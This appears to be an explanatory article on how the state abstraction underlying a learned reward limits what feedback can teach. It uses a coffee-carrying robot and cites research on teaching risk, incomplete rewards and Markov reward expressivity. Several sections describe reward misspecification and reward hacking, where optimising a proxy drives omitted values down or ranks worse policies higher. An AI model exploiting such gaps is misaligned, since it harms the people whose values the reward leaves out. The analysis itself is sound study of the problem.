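# Who chooses the state abstraction a learned reward is defined over

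## What is a state abstraction, and how does a reward depend on one?

A state abstraction is a function that replaces the full description of a situation with a simpler one. State abstractions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and learns which bring the most reward. Practical systems need them because the full description of even a small scene is usually too large to learn from. Engineers also often learn the reward from people's feedback instead of writing it down, both for robots and for the language models behind chatbots. A learned reward scores the simplified description of a situation, so two situations with the same description get the same score, even when the people who gave the feedback care a great deal about the difference. Whoever chooses the abstraction therefore decides which human concerns can affect the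 reward.

### A robot, a mug and a laptop

A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a desk. Sometimes a laptop is in between, and the laptop's owner wants the mug to go around it. Robotics researchers have used versions of this scene as a test for years, so it is a convenient example for defining the terms.

The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: the position of every joint of the arm, the tilt of the mug, how full it is, where the laptop lies. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated desk like this one, where each state is a list of 97 numbers for the positions and rotations of joints and objects. An *action* is something the robot can do next, here a small movement of its joints. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. A *reward* is a number attached to each state,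 higher when the state is better, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over time. Training searches for a policy with a high return.

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, puts these pieces in the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In that model, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. Robotics papers often leave γ out and simply add the rewards, because a task like carrying a mug takes a limited number of steps.

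### Three ways to describe the desk

An abstraction φ maps each state s to a description φ(s), and it merges two states if it gives them the same description. Many merges are harmless. Abel gives the example of an agent walking down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. On a grid N squares wide and M long, the agent's sideways position makes no difference to the best behaviour, so φ can drop it and leave M states instead of N × M. A merge is harmful when the people concerned value the merged states differently.

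The easiest kind of φ to read is a feature list. Suppose an engineer gives the robot two features, mug angle and path length. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) defines the angle feature as one minus the upward component of the direction in which the gripper points, which is 0 when the mug is upright and grows as it tips. Path length is the sum of the distances the mug moves from each moment to the next. These two features replace the 97 numbers, and neither includes the laptop's position. The same paper also defines a laptop feature, which is 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between gripper and laptop, or zero if that distance is more than 0.3 metres. Adding this feature gives a mug over the laptop and a mug over bare wood different descriptions. A mug just above the keyboard and a mug a metre above it still get the same description, because only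 horizontal distance counts. Whether treating them the same is harmful depends on the owner.

A grouping, or state aggregation, sorts states into bins and treats each bin as one state. An engineer might use four bins for the desk: mug upright and on its way, mug tilted and on its way, mug delivered, and mug dropped. These bins don't record whether the mug is over the laptop or over wood, so a reward defined on them is the same in both cases. Splitting each of the first two bins by what is under the mug gives six bins and lets the reward differ. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise notes that a policy based on the bins acts the same way in every state that shares a bin.

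An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a camera image, and a person can't read off what each number means. A scoring function turns the list into a reward. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a network's internal features can be treated as a state abstraction and the layers after them as the part that estimates value. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, built a robot reward this way. They froze a ready-made image encoder with 21 million parameters and trained only a small network on top, which takes two camera views and a written goal and outputs one number. The abstraction φ includes the cameras as well as the encoder. If the arm hides the laptop from both cameras, the pictures with and without a laptop are identical, and so are the scores. Krack and colleagues use two views to reduce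 such blind spots, but they report that two scenes can still look alike and have very different true rewards, and that their model cannot identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper. Two different pictures rarely produce exactly the same list of numbers, so whether an embedding merges two states is partly a matter of degree.

### How people teach a reward

In reward learning, the robot estimates the owner's reward from evidence that a person, the evaluator, supplies. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) sorts the evidence for robot arms into demonstrations, corrections, and preferences (also called comparisons).

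In a demonstration, the owner guides the arm by hand through the whole trip. The learner assumes that this route scores higher than the others the owner could have taken, and looks for a reward under which it does. Getting a whole trip right at once is hard. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The demonstrations then provide good evidence about the laptop but poor evidence about people.

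A correction covers only part of a robot's trip. The robot is moving by itself when its owner sees it heading for a laptop and pushes the arm aside. The learner assumes the new path is better than the old one, but the push doesn't show why. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, observe that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture. A learner can explain the push by any of these changes and get the reason wrong.

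In a comparison, the robot shows two trips and the owner picks the better one without touching anything. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of such answers, the more a trip's reward exceeds the other's, the more likely the owner is to pick it. If the rewards are equal, the owner is equally likely to pick either trip. Comparisons take people little effort. Chatbot developers also rely on them, asking people to choose between two responses to the same prompt.

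### Equal descriptions, equal rewards

Whatever the evidence, the learner fits it with a reward of the form

r(s) = g(φ(s)),

where g is the scoring function. With a feature list, g is often a weighted sum: the robot has φ from the start, as Mehta and Losey explain, and has to learn the weights. With an embedding, g is usually a small network. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then g(φ(s₁)) = g(φ(s₂)) for every g there is, so merged states get equal reward no matter what feedback people give. Some systems train φ and g together. The equation then holds for whatever φ the training ends with.

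*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a small chatbot example in which the state is a prompt together with a response. Two responses differ only in the second of two yes-or-no features, and people prefer one of them two-thirds of the time. An abstraction φ that keeps only the first feature gives both responses the same description, so the reward model must predict an even split. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the two-thirds preference, but the model would still predict one half. The resulting error can be calculated.

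The engineer's φ contains only mug angle and path length. The robot might offer two mirror-image trips that are equally long and steady, one over the laptop on the left and one over bare wood on the right. Both trips have the same features and therefore the same reward under any weights, so the weights don't change even if the owner picks the right-hand trip a thousand times.

The problem is worse when the routes differ in length. Say the straight route over the laptop is 80 centimetres and the detour is 110. When the laptop is there, the owner always picks the detour. With these two features, the learner can fit that choice only by giving length a positive weight, so the reward favours long trips. On days without a laptop, the owner picks the short route. The learner now has examples of opposite choices between the same two lengths. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the best fit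 is a weight of zero, and the robot doesn't learn to avoid the laptop or to save distance.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) deliberately tested this limit in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot had three features, which were efficiency, the cup's closeness to the table, and the cup's distance from a laptop. They computed a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, which none of these features could represent. The robot's estimate was then spread almost evenly over all the feature weightings it could hold, with low confidence in each.

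Ngui and colleagues wanted a robot to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. One older method in their comparison takes positions as input but not attributes such as open or closed, so its state abstraction merges the two kinds of cup. They gave it equal numbers of examples with an open cup and with a closed cup, the latter meant to teach that the laptop no longer mattered, and it learned the same cost for both. Two models that did receive the attributes had close to zero error on the closed cup. The researchers produced the examples themselves, so the test is a poor guide to how ordinary users would teach, but the older method would have treated the two cups alike with any teacher.

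So if φ omits the laptop, feedback can teach the robot to avoid it only through something else in φ that happens to correlate with the laptop's position. For example, if φ includes the mug's position and the laptop always lies in the same spot, the learner can penalise that spot, and the robot will avoid the laptop until somebody moves it. Peng and colleagues check for this false success by moving the laptop between training and test.

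### Two other ways to ruin a laptop

A robot may carry coffee over a laptop even with a good φ, because its reward can contain the right features with the wrong weights. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this misweighting and gives the example of a traffic reward that covers both commute time and acceleration but gets their relative importance wrong. In the coffee case, φ would include the laptop feature, but the reward would give it too little weight relative to path length, so the robot would take the shorter path over the laptop. Feedback can correct the weights. Merker and colleagues direct the robot's next questions at the features it learned poorly from inattentive demonstrations. In simulation, this outperformed the standard starting point for choosing questions by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. The method assumes that someone has already supplied the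 candidate features.

The same 2022 paper also describes scope errors, which are closer to merging. A city that monitors speeds only on highways gives the same score whether local streets are jammed or clear, and traffic moves onto those streets. An intermediate case is a feature that φ contains but computes badly, such as distance to a laptop learned from too few examples. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng want robots to distinguish this from a missing feature, because the remedy is more data on the existing feature rather than a new feature.

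The policy may also be poor even though the reward is right. Abel describes how a learner that always takes the action that looks best so far can settle on behaviour that is promising locally but bad overall. The mug robot's reward might correctly penalise passing over the laptop, but the robot might never have tried the detour. This is hard to diagnose from outside. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports that you cannot tell from reward alone whether an agent failed to pick up the state of its task or picked it up and still earned little. Its experiments use a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the state from the network's internal numbers. Better optimisation fixes a poor policy but not a harmful merge, and it may make the merge's damage more consistent, since a strong optimiser finds the short route over the laptop every time.

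We can distinguish most of these cases by comparing the rewards of two states that differ only in whether a laptop lies under the mug. If the rewards are equal under every possible g, φ has merged the states. If they differ by too little, the problem is probably in the weights. If they differ as they should and the coffee still goes over the keyboard, the problem is probably in the optimiser.

### Who fixes φ

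An engineer fixes φ by writing the feature list; Bobu and Peng say that such hand-made features "function as state-space abstractions". φ can also be learned through a training objective. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains φ partly to recover which action led from one state to the next, and an encoder can drop whatever does not help with its training task. Peng and colleagues use a language model to propose the feature that seems to be missing and write the code to compute it. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) also uses language models to choose the abstraction, and in *Masked IRL* (2025) a model marks which parts of the state matter, though the paper warns that these marks can be wrong. For chatbots, the choice may fall to whoever writes the rubric, a list of criteria that a judge, often another language model, uses to score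 a response. A quality with no criterion earns no points. Finally, the evaluator matters because people judge from what they observe and not from the full state, as Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) stress in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. An owner who watches the trip on a screen that cuts off the laptop will give the same answers whether or not the laptop is there. φ may well include the laptop, and g could score the two states differently, but the feedback provides no information for setting that difference.

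## What can a reward not express once states are merged, and what does that cost?

Suppose the coffee robot's state abstraction has a group called "over the desk", which merges a mug over a bare desk with a mug over a laptop. The owner values a trip over a bare desk at +1 and a trip over a laptop at −10, and laptops lie on 5% of the desks in the training data. The learner has to give both kinds of trip the same value, and a least-squares fit assigns them the mean, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. A detour around the desk is worth 0, so the robot always goes straight over the desk, even when there is a laptop on it.

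With a reward that included the laptop, the robot would cross the bare desks, go around the others and earn 0.95 a trip on average. Merging the states therefore lowers the average by 0.5 a trip, even in the office that supplied the data. In an office where half the desks hold laptops, the straight route earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5 on average, but the robot still takes it because its reward for that route is still 0.45. With a reward that included the laptop, it would earn 0.5. The loss has grown from 0.5 to 5 a trip, although the owner's preferences haven't changed.

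Retraining in the new office recovers most of this loss. The fitted reward for "over the desk" drops to −4.5, so the robot takes the detour everywhere and earns 0. This is still 0.5 less than it could earn, because it now carries the mug around empty desks too. The right route depends on the desk, but with a single reward for "over the desk", the robot can only learn to cross all of them or none.

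### The part of the reward that is out of reach

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give a general version of this arithmetic for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A teacher knows all the features that matter, and a learner tries to copy the teacher's demonstrations from a poorer description. Their notation differs from the one used so far: φ(s) is the teacher's full feature list, and the learner's state abstraction is Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that can delete features, add them together or reweight them. The true reward is

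R(s) = ⟨w*, φ(s)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum and the weights w* have length 1. A policy's feature counts μ(π) are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average, so its true return is ⟨w*, μ(π)⟩. The learner only has Aμ(π) to go on.

Some changes in the features leave the learner's description exactly as it was. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, and together they form the kernel of A. If the feature counts of two policies differ by a vector in the kernel, every reward the learner can form gives the two policies the same return. The *teaching risk* measures how much this can matter:

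ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of ⟨w*, v⟩ over all v in the kernel of A with length at most 1.

Geometrically, it is the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the learner's policy matches the teacher's perfectly in the learner's own description, then

|⟨w*, μ(teacher)⟩ − ⟨w*, μ(learner)⟩| ≤ ρ(A; w*) × ‖μ(teacher) − μ(learner)‖.

If w* = (0.6, 0.8) and the learner's description contains only the first feature, the kernel consists of all changes in the second feature alone, and the risk is 0.8. Policies with feature counts (5, 3) and (5, −2) look identical to the learner because both have a first count of 5. Their true returns are 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 and 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, a gap of 4. The counts are a distance of 5 apart, so the bound on the gap is 0.8 × 5 = 4, which equals the actual gap.

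Merging two states corresponds to a matrix that adds their counts. In the desk example, the two features count crossings of bare desks and crossings of laptops, and their weights are proportional to (1, −10). The matrix's kernel consists of one-for-one swaps between the two kinds of crossing, which leave the total count unchanged. The risk is 11/√202, or about 0.77. If the owner valued both kinds of crossing equally, the risk would be 0.

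Real learners match their teachers only roughly. Haug and colleagues show that if the counts in the learner's description agree to within ε, the gap in true return is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) × D,

where σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches or shrinks a vector at right angles to the kernel, and D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. More demonstrations can shrink ε, but they do nothing to the second term.

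The bound is pessimistic in practice. In experiments on 20 × 20 grids, divided into 100 blocks with random reward weights, learners had random matrices A. Their results varied less as the risk fell, as the theory predicts, but they often did well even at fairly high risk. Doing well was easier when the discount factor was close to 1, because an agent with plenty of time needs to know of only one good spot, even a distant one. In other tests the teacher could add features from a fixed list (with no such limit, it could simply add the true reward). Adding whichever feature cut the risk most worked consistently better than adding one at random, but choosing features this way requires the teacher to know w*.

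### Perfect demonstrations of the wrong thing

The same paper gives a small example where flawless teaching can lead to the worst possible result. Five cells lie in a row, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and must step left or right each turn. The best policy is to go right until the end of the row, then alternate between cells 4 and 5. The learner's description has only one feature, whether the agent is in the middle cell.

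The mirror image of the best policy heads left and goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2. Averaged over the starting cells, it visits the middle as often as the best policy does, and at the same times, so demonstrations of the best policy fit both policies equally well. But the mirror image is the worst possible policy, because the rewards on the left are those on the right with the sign reversed. The teaching risk is 1, the highest possible, because the only cell in the learner's description is the only cell whose reward is zero.

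The teacher can do better by demonstrating a policy with a lower return. Suppose the demonstrations go to the middle and then alternate between cells 3 and 4. The only other deterministic policy that fits them alternates between cells 2 and 3, which is bad but much better than staying at the left-hand end. The teacher gives up some return in the good case to avoid a much larger loss in the bad one. To choose these demonstrations, though, the teacher has to know what the learner's state description leaves out, and the owner of a coffee robot usually doesn't.

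An optimal policy can also look suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can form. In the earlier example, w* = (0.6, 0.8) and the learner sees only the first feature. If the feature counts that policies can reach fill a disc of radius 1 around zero, the best policy is at (0.6, 0.8), with a true return of 1. A positive weight on the visible feature makes the policy at (1, 0) optimal, and a negative weight makes the one at (−1, 0) optimal. The best policy has only 0.6 on that feature, so it is optimal under neither. Haug and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the risk is above 0. A learner that searches for a nonzero reward under which an expert's behaviour is optimal will then find none, and may wrongly conclude that the expert made mistakes.

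The proof assumes that the set of reachable feature counts has a smooth boundary, like a disc's. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the set has flat sides and corners, and the conclusion can fail at a corner. If the disc were a square with corners at (±1, ±1), the best policy would be at (1, 1), with a true return of 1.4. It would tie for first place on the visible feature with the policy at (1, −1), whose true return is −0.2, so the learner would be no better off. A more reassuring companion theorem shows that when the risk is small, some reward the learner can form rates the truly best policy as nearly optimal.

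### Why optimisation makes an omission worse

Unlike a learner that copies a demonstrator, a robot that maximises a reward has nobody's behaviour to stay close to, and it will give up a lot of an omitted feature if doing so gains a little of an included one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when this ruins the result. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The robot's reward depends on only J of the attributes, with J less than L, so it merges all states that differ only in the rest. The attributes compete for shared resources because a cost function that rises with every attribute has to stay below a limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

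Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, and each attribute can fall as low as 0. As the system moves resources to the two rewarded attributes, it passes through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility reaches its maximum of 20. The reward can still increase, so the system continues to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). Utility there is 14.1, lower than at the start, even though a check at the midpoint would have shown an improvement.

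Wherever optimisation settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher reward. In some cases these minimums may be tolerable.

The paper's main theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. Under this condition, optimising any fixed incomplete reward will eventually take the person below any given level of utility, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens exactly when, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact, which here amounts to being bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the given level. Diminishing returns are the typical reason. An attribute's extra utility per unit of resource shrinks towards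 zero as the attribute grows, so the robot uses more and more resources for each further gain in utility.

When the boundedness condition fails, a robot can maximize some incomplete reward while utility keeps rising back to a fixed level. High floors, as in the recommendation example, limit the loss. When the omitted attributes don't use the same resources as the rewarded ones, the robot gains nothing by lowering them, so the argument doesn't apply. In the coffee robot example, the laptop is at risk because the shortest route crosses the desk. If the shortest route avoided laptops, a reward based on path length could omit them without harm.

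The theorem also applies only if the reward stays fixed and the robot is free to change everything. If the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, a suitably chosen reward rises only when utility does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the reward with one that covers whichever attributes currently matter most. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly and wastes no resources. If the robot may destroy resources for a tiny gain, the person gets the best guarantee by switching it off immediately.

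The problem also affects a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders and may then deviate from those orders, a case studied in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021). If the robot's model of the person's preferences leaves out something they care about, it goes on taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) argues that, for very capable systems, any misspecification, however small, leaves room for some catastrophic reward. But the paper proves only that such rewards exist. The one in its proof is admittedly unnatural, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that training would produce anything like it.

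Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead estimate how much information about people's true values a reward has to contain before a capable agent can safely maximise it. One version of their theorem is about merging. It sorts outcomes into cells, and all the outcomes in a cell have the same true value, so none of the merges is harmful. The information needed is still at least

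(1/p) × K,

where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can reach any particular cell, and K grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because many safe cells will turn out to be unreachable, so the reward has to identify a long list of alternatives. Even a perfect grouping therefore leaves the work of finding out what each group is worth.

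The amount of work required depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach millions of terabytes in their example of a coding agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the agent needs millions of them. They also assume that the value of one cell gives no information about the value of another, which they call an extreme case. People's values are more regular than that. Someone who doesn't want coffee on a laptop probably doesn't want it on a tablet. The same paper finds that a weaker optimiser can do well where a stronger one fails. If the agent has to stay close enough to its default behaviour, some reward containing very little information still improves on that default.

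### Merging different pasts

A reward over single states can merge different pasts as well as different present situations, because it gives a state the same score however the robot got there. For example, the owner may want a robot to cross a desk only after asking. If the state doesn't record whether the robot asked, the reward can't depend on it.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. This holds for each of the three ways the paper defines a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. If the state is just the agent's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better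 than all the others.

In a version of their two-state example, a robot alternates between two desks and puts down a red or a blue cup at each visit. The owner wants the desks to have different colours and doesn't mind which gets which. The state is the desk the robot is at, so a policy is a choice of colour for each desk, and its return is one amount for the colour at the first desk plus another for the colour at the second. The returns of the two acceptable policies, red-blue and blue-red, add up to the same total as those of red-red and blue-blue, because each pair uses each colour once at each desk. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the unacceptable ones. If the reward is higher for red at the first desk and for blue at the second, red-blue has the highest return but blue-red has the lowest.

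The remedy is to put some history into the state. If the state includes the colour of the last cup, a reward for each change of colour expresses the task perfectly. Abel and colleagues generally set history-based rewards aside because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that such rewards are hard to learn, so somebody has to decide which parts of the past to keep.

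These failures also occur outside contrived examples. The researchers sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all their settings some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The result depends on what counts as expressing a task. If the owner only wants to avoid blue cups on both desks, a reward for red cups works when the acceptable policies may have different returns, but no reward works when they must all have the same return.

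Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that their impossibility proofs only supply a counterexample for each type of task. That paper derives exact conditions for three further classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

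### When merging costs nothing

The bound on a learner's loss is the teaching risk multiplied by the distance between two policies' feature counts, so it is zero when either factor is zero. The teaching risk is zero when people value the merged states equally. For example, a reward can merge states that differ only in whether a mug crosses an oak desk or a pine one, because people don't care which desk it is. Planning with merged states requires more than equal value, so tests such as bisimulation also compare what happens next.

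The other factor is zero when no available policy changes how often each merged state occurs. If the reward has the right average, a weaker condition is enough. Policies may change how often the group occurs, as long as they don't change the mix of states inside it. Suppose the coffee robot has no camera or other way to detect laptops. It can cross every desk or none, and 5% of its crossings go over a laptop whatever it does. The fitted value of 0.45 is then the correct value of a crossing, and the merge does no harm while the share of laptops stays at 5%. The merge becomes harmful if the robot gets a camera that its policy can use but the reward stays the same. A policy that crosses only bare desks is then possible and would earn 0.95 a trip, but the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer it.

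Merging states that people value differently doesn't always change decisions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, but the reward merges the rooms and gives 1 for each. A choice with a higher reward is never worse for the owner, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen were worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom would still earn more reward than cleaning only the kitchen, even though the two rooms together are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

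Even the safe version is safe only if the robot makes definite choices. Suppose it can also clean the kitchen with a probability of 90% and otherwise do nothing. This is worth 1.8 to the owner on average but earns a reward of only 0.9. Cleaning the attic for certain earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, so the reward ranks the worse option higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every randomised policy is available, the only rewards that never rank a worse policy above a better one are those that rate all policies equally and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same is true if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always a safe reward that differs from the true one. The researchers consider their definition arguably too strict, since it counts any possible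 reversal, including ones that training is very unlikely to reach.

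## When does reinforcement learning theory call grouping states safe?

In most of reinforcement learning, engineers know the reward from the start and group states to save computation. They call a grouping safe if an agent that plans over the groups does as well as one that plans over the individual states. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman organized the known ways of grouping states into one scheme, and Abel gives their definitions and theorems. The scheme sorts groupings by what the states in a group must share, from the strictest requirement to the loosest.

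Most of the requirements concern the optimal action value Q*(s, a), the average return an agent gets if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on.

### Three ways to group four states

Suppose the coffee robot can go or wait at each step. Delivering hot coffee earns 10 and delivering cold coffee earns 1. Waiting with hot coffee earns 2, because the owner can finish a phone call, but the coffee goes cold. Going from the hallway takes the robot to the oak desk with the coffee still hot, and earns 1 for a letter it drops off on the way. The discount factor is 0.9.

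| State | Go | Wait | Q*(go) | Q*(wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak desk, hot coffee | earns 10, trip ends | earns 2, coffee goes cold | 10 | 2.9 |
| Pine desk, hot coffee | earns 10, trip ends | earns 2, coffee goes cold | 10 | 2.9 |
| Hallway, hot coffee | earns 1, robot reaches the oak desk | earns 2, coffee goes cold | 10 | 2.9 |
| Cold coffee | earns 1, trip ends | earns 0, coffee stays cold | 1 | 0.9 |

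Going from the hallway is worth 10 because the robot gets a reward of 1 now and 0.9 × 10 for the delivery one step later. Waiting with hot coffee is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, because the best the robot can do afterwards is deliver the coffee cold.

Bisimulation is the strictest of the three requirements. Two states may share a group only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. The two desks can share a group, but the hallway can't join them, because going on earns 1 there instead of 10 and doesn't end the trip. Bisimulation therefore sorts the four states into three groups.

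If the requirement is equal optimal action values, states can be grouped when each action has the same Q*(s, a) in all of them, even if the return comes about differently. The hallway can now be grouped with the two desks, and only the cold coffee stays separate.

The loosest requirement is that the best action is the same. Going is best in all four states, so they form a single group.

Any grouping that satisfies a stricter requirement also satisfies the looser ones. The full scheme has two more classes. One requires equal action values under every policy, and falls between bisimulation and equal optimal action values. The other requires the same best action with the same value, and falls between equal optimal action values and equal best action. If waiting in the hallway earned 1 instead of 2, the hallway could still be grouped with the desks under this last requirement, but its optimal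 action values would no longer equal theirs.

Many researchers use "bisimulation" and "model irrelevance" for the same requirement, but *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* separates them and finds that bisimulation, as defined there, allows coarser groups than model irrelevance does.

### Planning with averages

To plan over groups, an agent needs a reward and transition probabilities for each group, usually computed as weighted averages over the states inside. If the two desks and the hallway form a group with equal weights, going earns (10 + 10 + 1)/3 = 7 on average and leaves the robot in the group one time in three. The value V of going satisfies V = 7 + 0.9 × V/3, so V = 10, which is the true value in all three states. Any other weights give the same answer.

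With all four states in one group, the averages are misleading. Waiting earns (2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.5 on average and never leaves the group, so the robot expects 1.5 at every step, worth 15 in total. It expects less than 9 from going, so it waits forever, and with hot coffee it earns 2 instead of 10. The robot could still follow the rule "always go", which treats all four states alike, but planning with these averages doesn't find that rule.

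Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning over groups gives an optimal policy in every class except the loosest. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, works when the states in each group have the same optimal action values or meet a stricter condition. If they share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle unless the agent keeps to a fixed way of behaving, although the policy derived from them is still optimal.

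The same paper tests the classes on a small grid world whose states have four variables: column, row, colour and a counter. Grouping states with equal optimal action values required keeping the column, row and colour. Grouping those with the same best action and the same value for it required the column and row, and grouping by best action alone required only the column. But planning with just the column gave a suboptimal policy.

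Fixed averages can also fail because the mix of states inside a group depends on what the agent has been doing. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has an example with four states, two of which share a group. The average gives one action a 50% chance of leading from this group to a particular neighbouring group. But if the agent has just come from that neighbour by a known action, the outcome is certain. Averages that were accurate can become wrong as the agent learns and changes its behaviour.

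### When values are only nearly equal

Two real situations rarely have exactly the same values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, let states share a group if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the agent's loss of return, from any starting state, is at most

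2ε/(1 − γ)².

In the proof, averaging inside a group introduces an error of at most ε, which recurs at every later step with a discount, so action values computed over groups are off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). An agent that compares two such values may overrate one action and underrate the other, so the action it picks can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). It can make a mistake of this size at every step, so the discounted mistakes add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

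With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, a fifth of that return. If ε is 0.05 or more, the bound is at least 10, so it rules nothing out. When the agent looks further ahead, the groups must be tighter for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, but the bound at ε = 0.01 is 200. These are worst cases, and the actual loss can be much smaller.

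One might expect a better guarantee from approximate bisimulation, since exact bisimulation is the strictest class. In fact the bound is much looser. If rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε within each group, Abel and colleagues get

2ε × (1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³,

where N is the number of original states. Small differences in the probability of reaching each state can add up over all of them. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, the bound is useless unless ε is below about 0.000055.

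Near-equality also doesn't define groups uniquely. State A can be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are more than ε apart, so someone has to decide where B belongs. Abel's thesis avoids this by dividing the range of action values into intervals of width d and grouping states whose values fall into the same intervals. The loss is then at most 2d/(1 − γ)² for rewards between 0 and 1. Two almost identical states can still be put in different groups if their values are on opposite sides of a boundary.

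An agent also cannot know Q* until it has solved the task, which grouping was supposed to make easier. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer approximate criteria, because an agent can often estimate rough similarity without fully solving the task.

### The guarantees need a reward to start from

This difficulty is more serious in reward learning. Bisimulation compares rewards directly, and the optimal action values and the best action are calculated from the reward. But in reward learning the reward is not yet known, and the learner estimates it through the same state abstraction φ whose safety is in question.

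Testing a grouping against a reward learned over it can't reveal that people value the merged states differently. Merged states always have equal learned rewards, so the part of the bisimulation test that compares rewards can't fail. For example, the earlier group "over the desk" merged bare desks with desks that had laptops on them. If every crossing ends the trip, the two kinds of crossing have the same learned reward and the same next step, so the merge passes the test. It would fail with the owner's actual values of +1 and −10. The part of the test that compares transitions can still fail, so an engineer may discover that two merged states lead to different places.

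Only a grouping that merges nothing is safe under every possible reward, because for any two different states, some reward gives 1 to one and 0 to the other. A useful test of safety therefore needs a limit on what people could care about, and that limit has to come from outside the theory. Calculating the teaching risk also requires outside information, namely the true weights.

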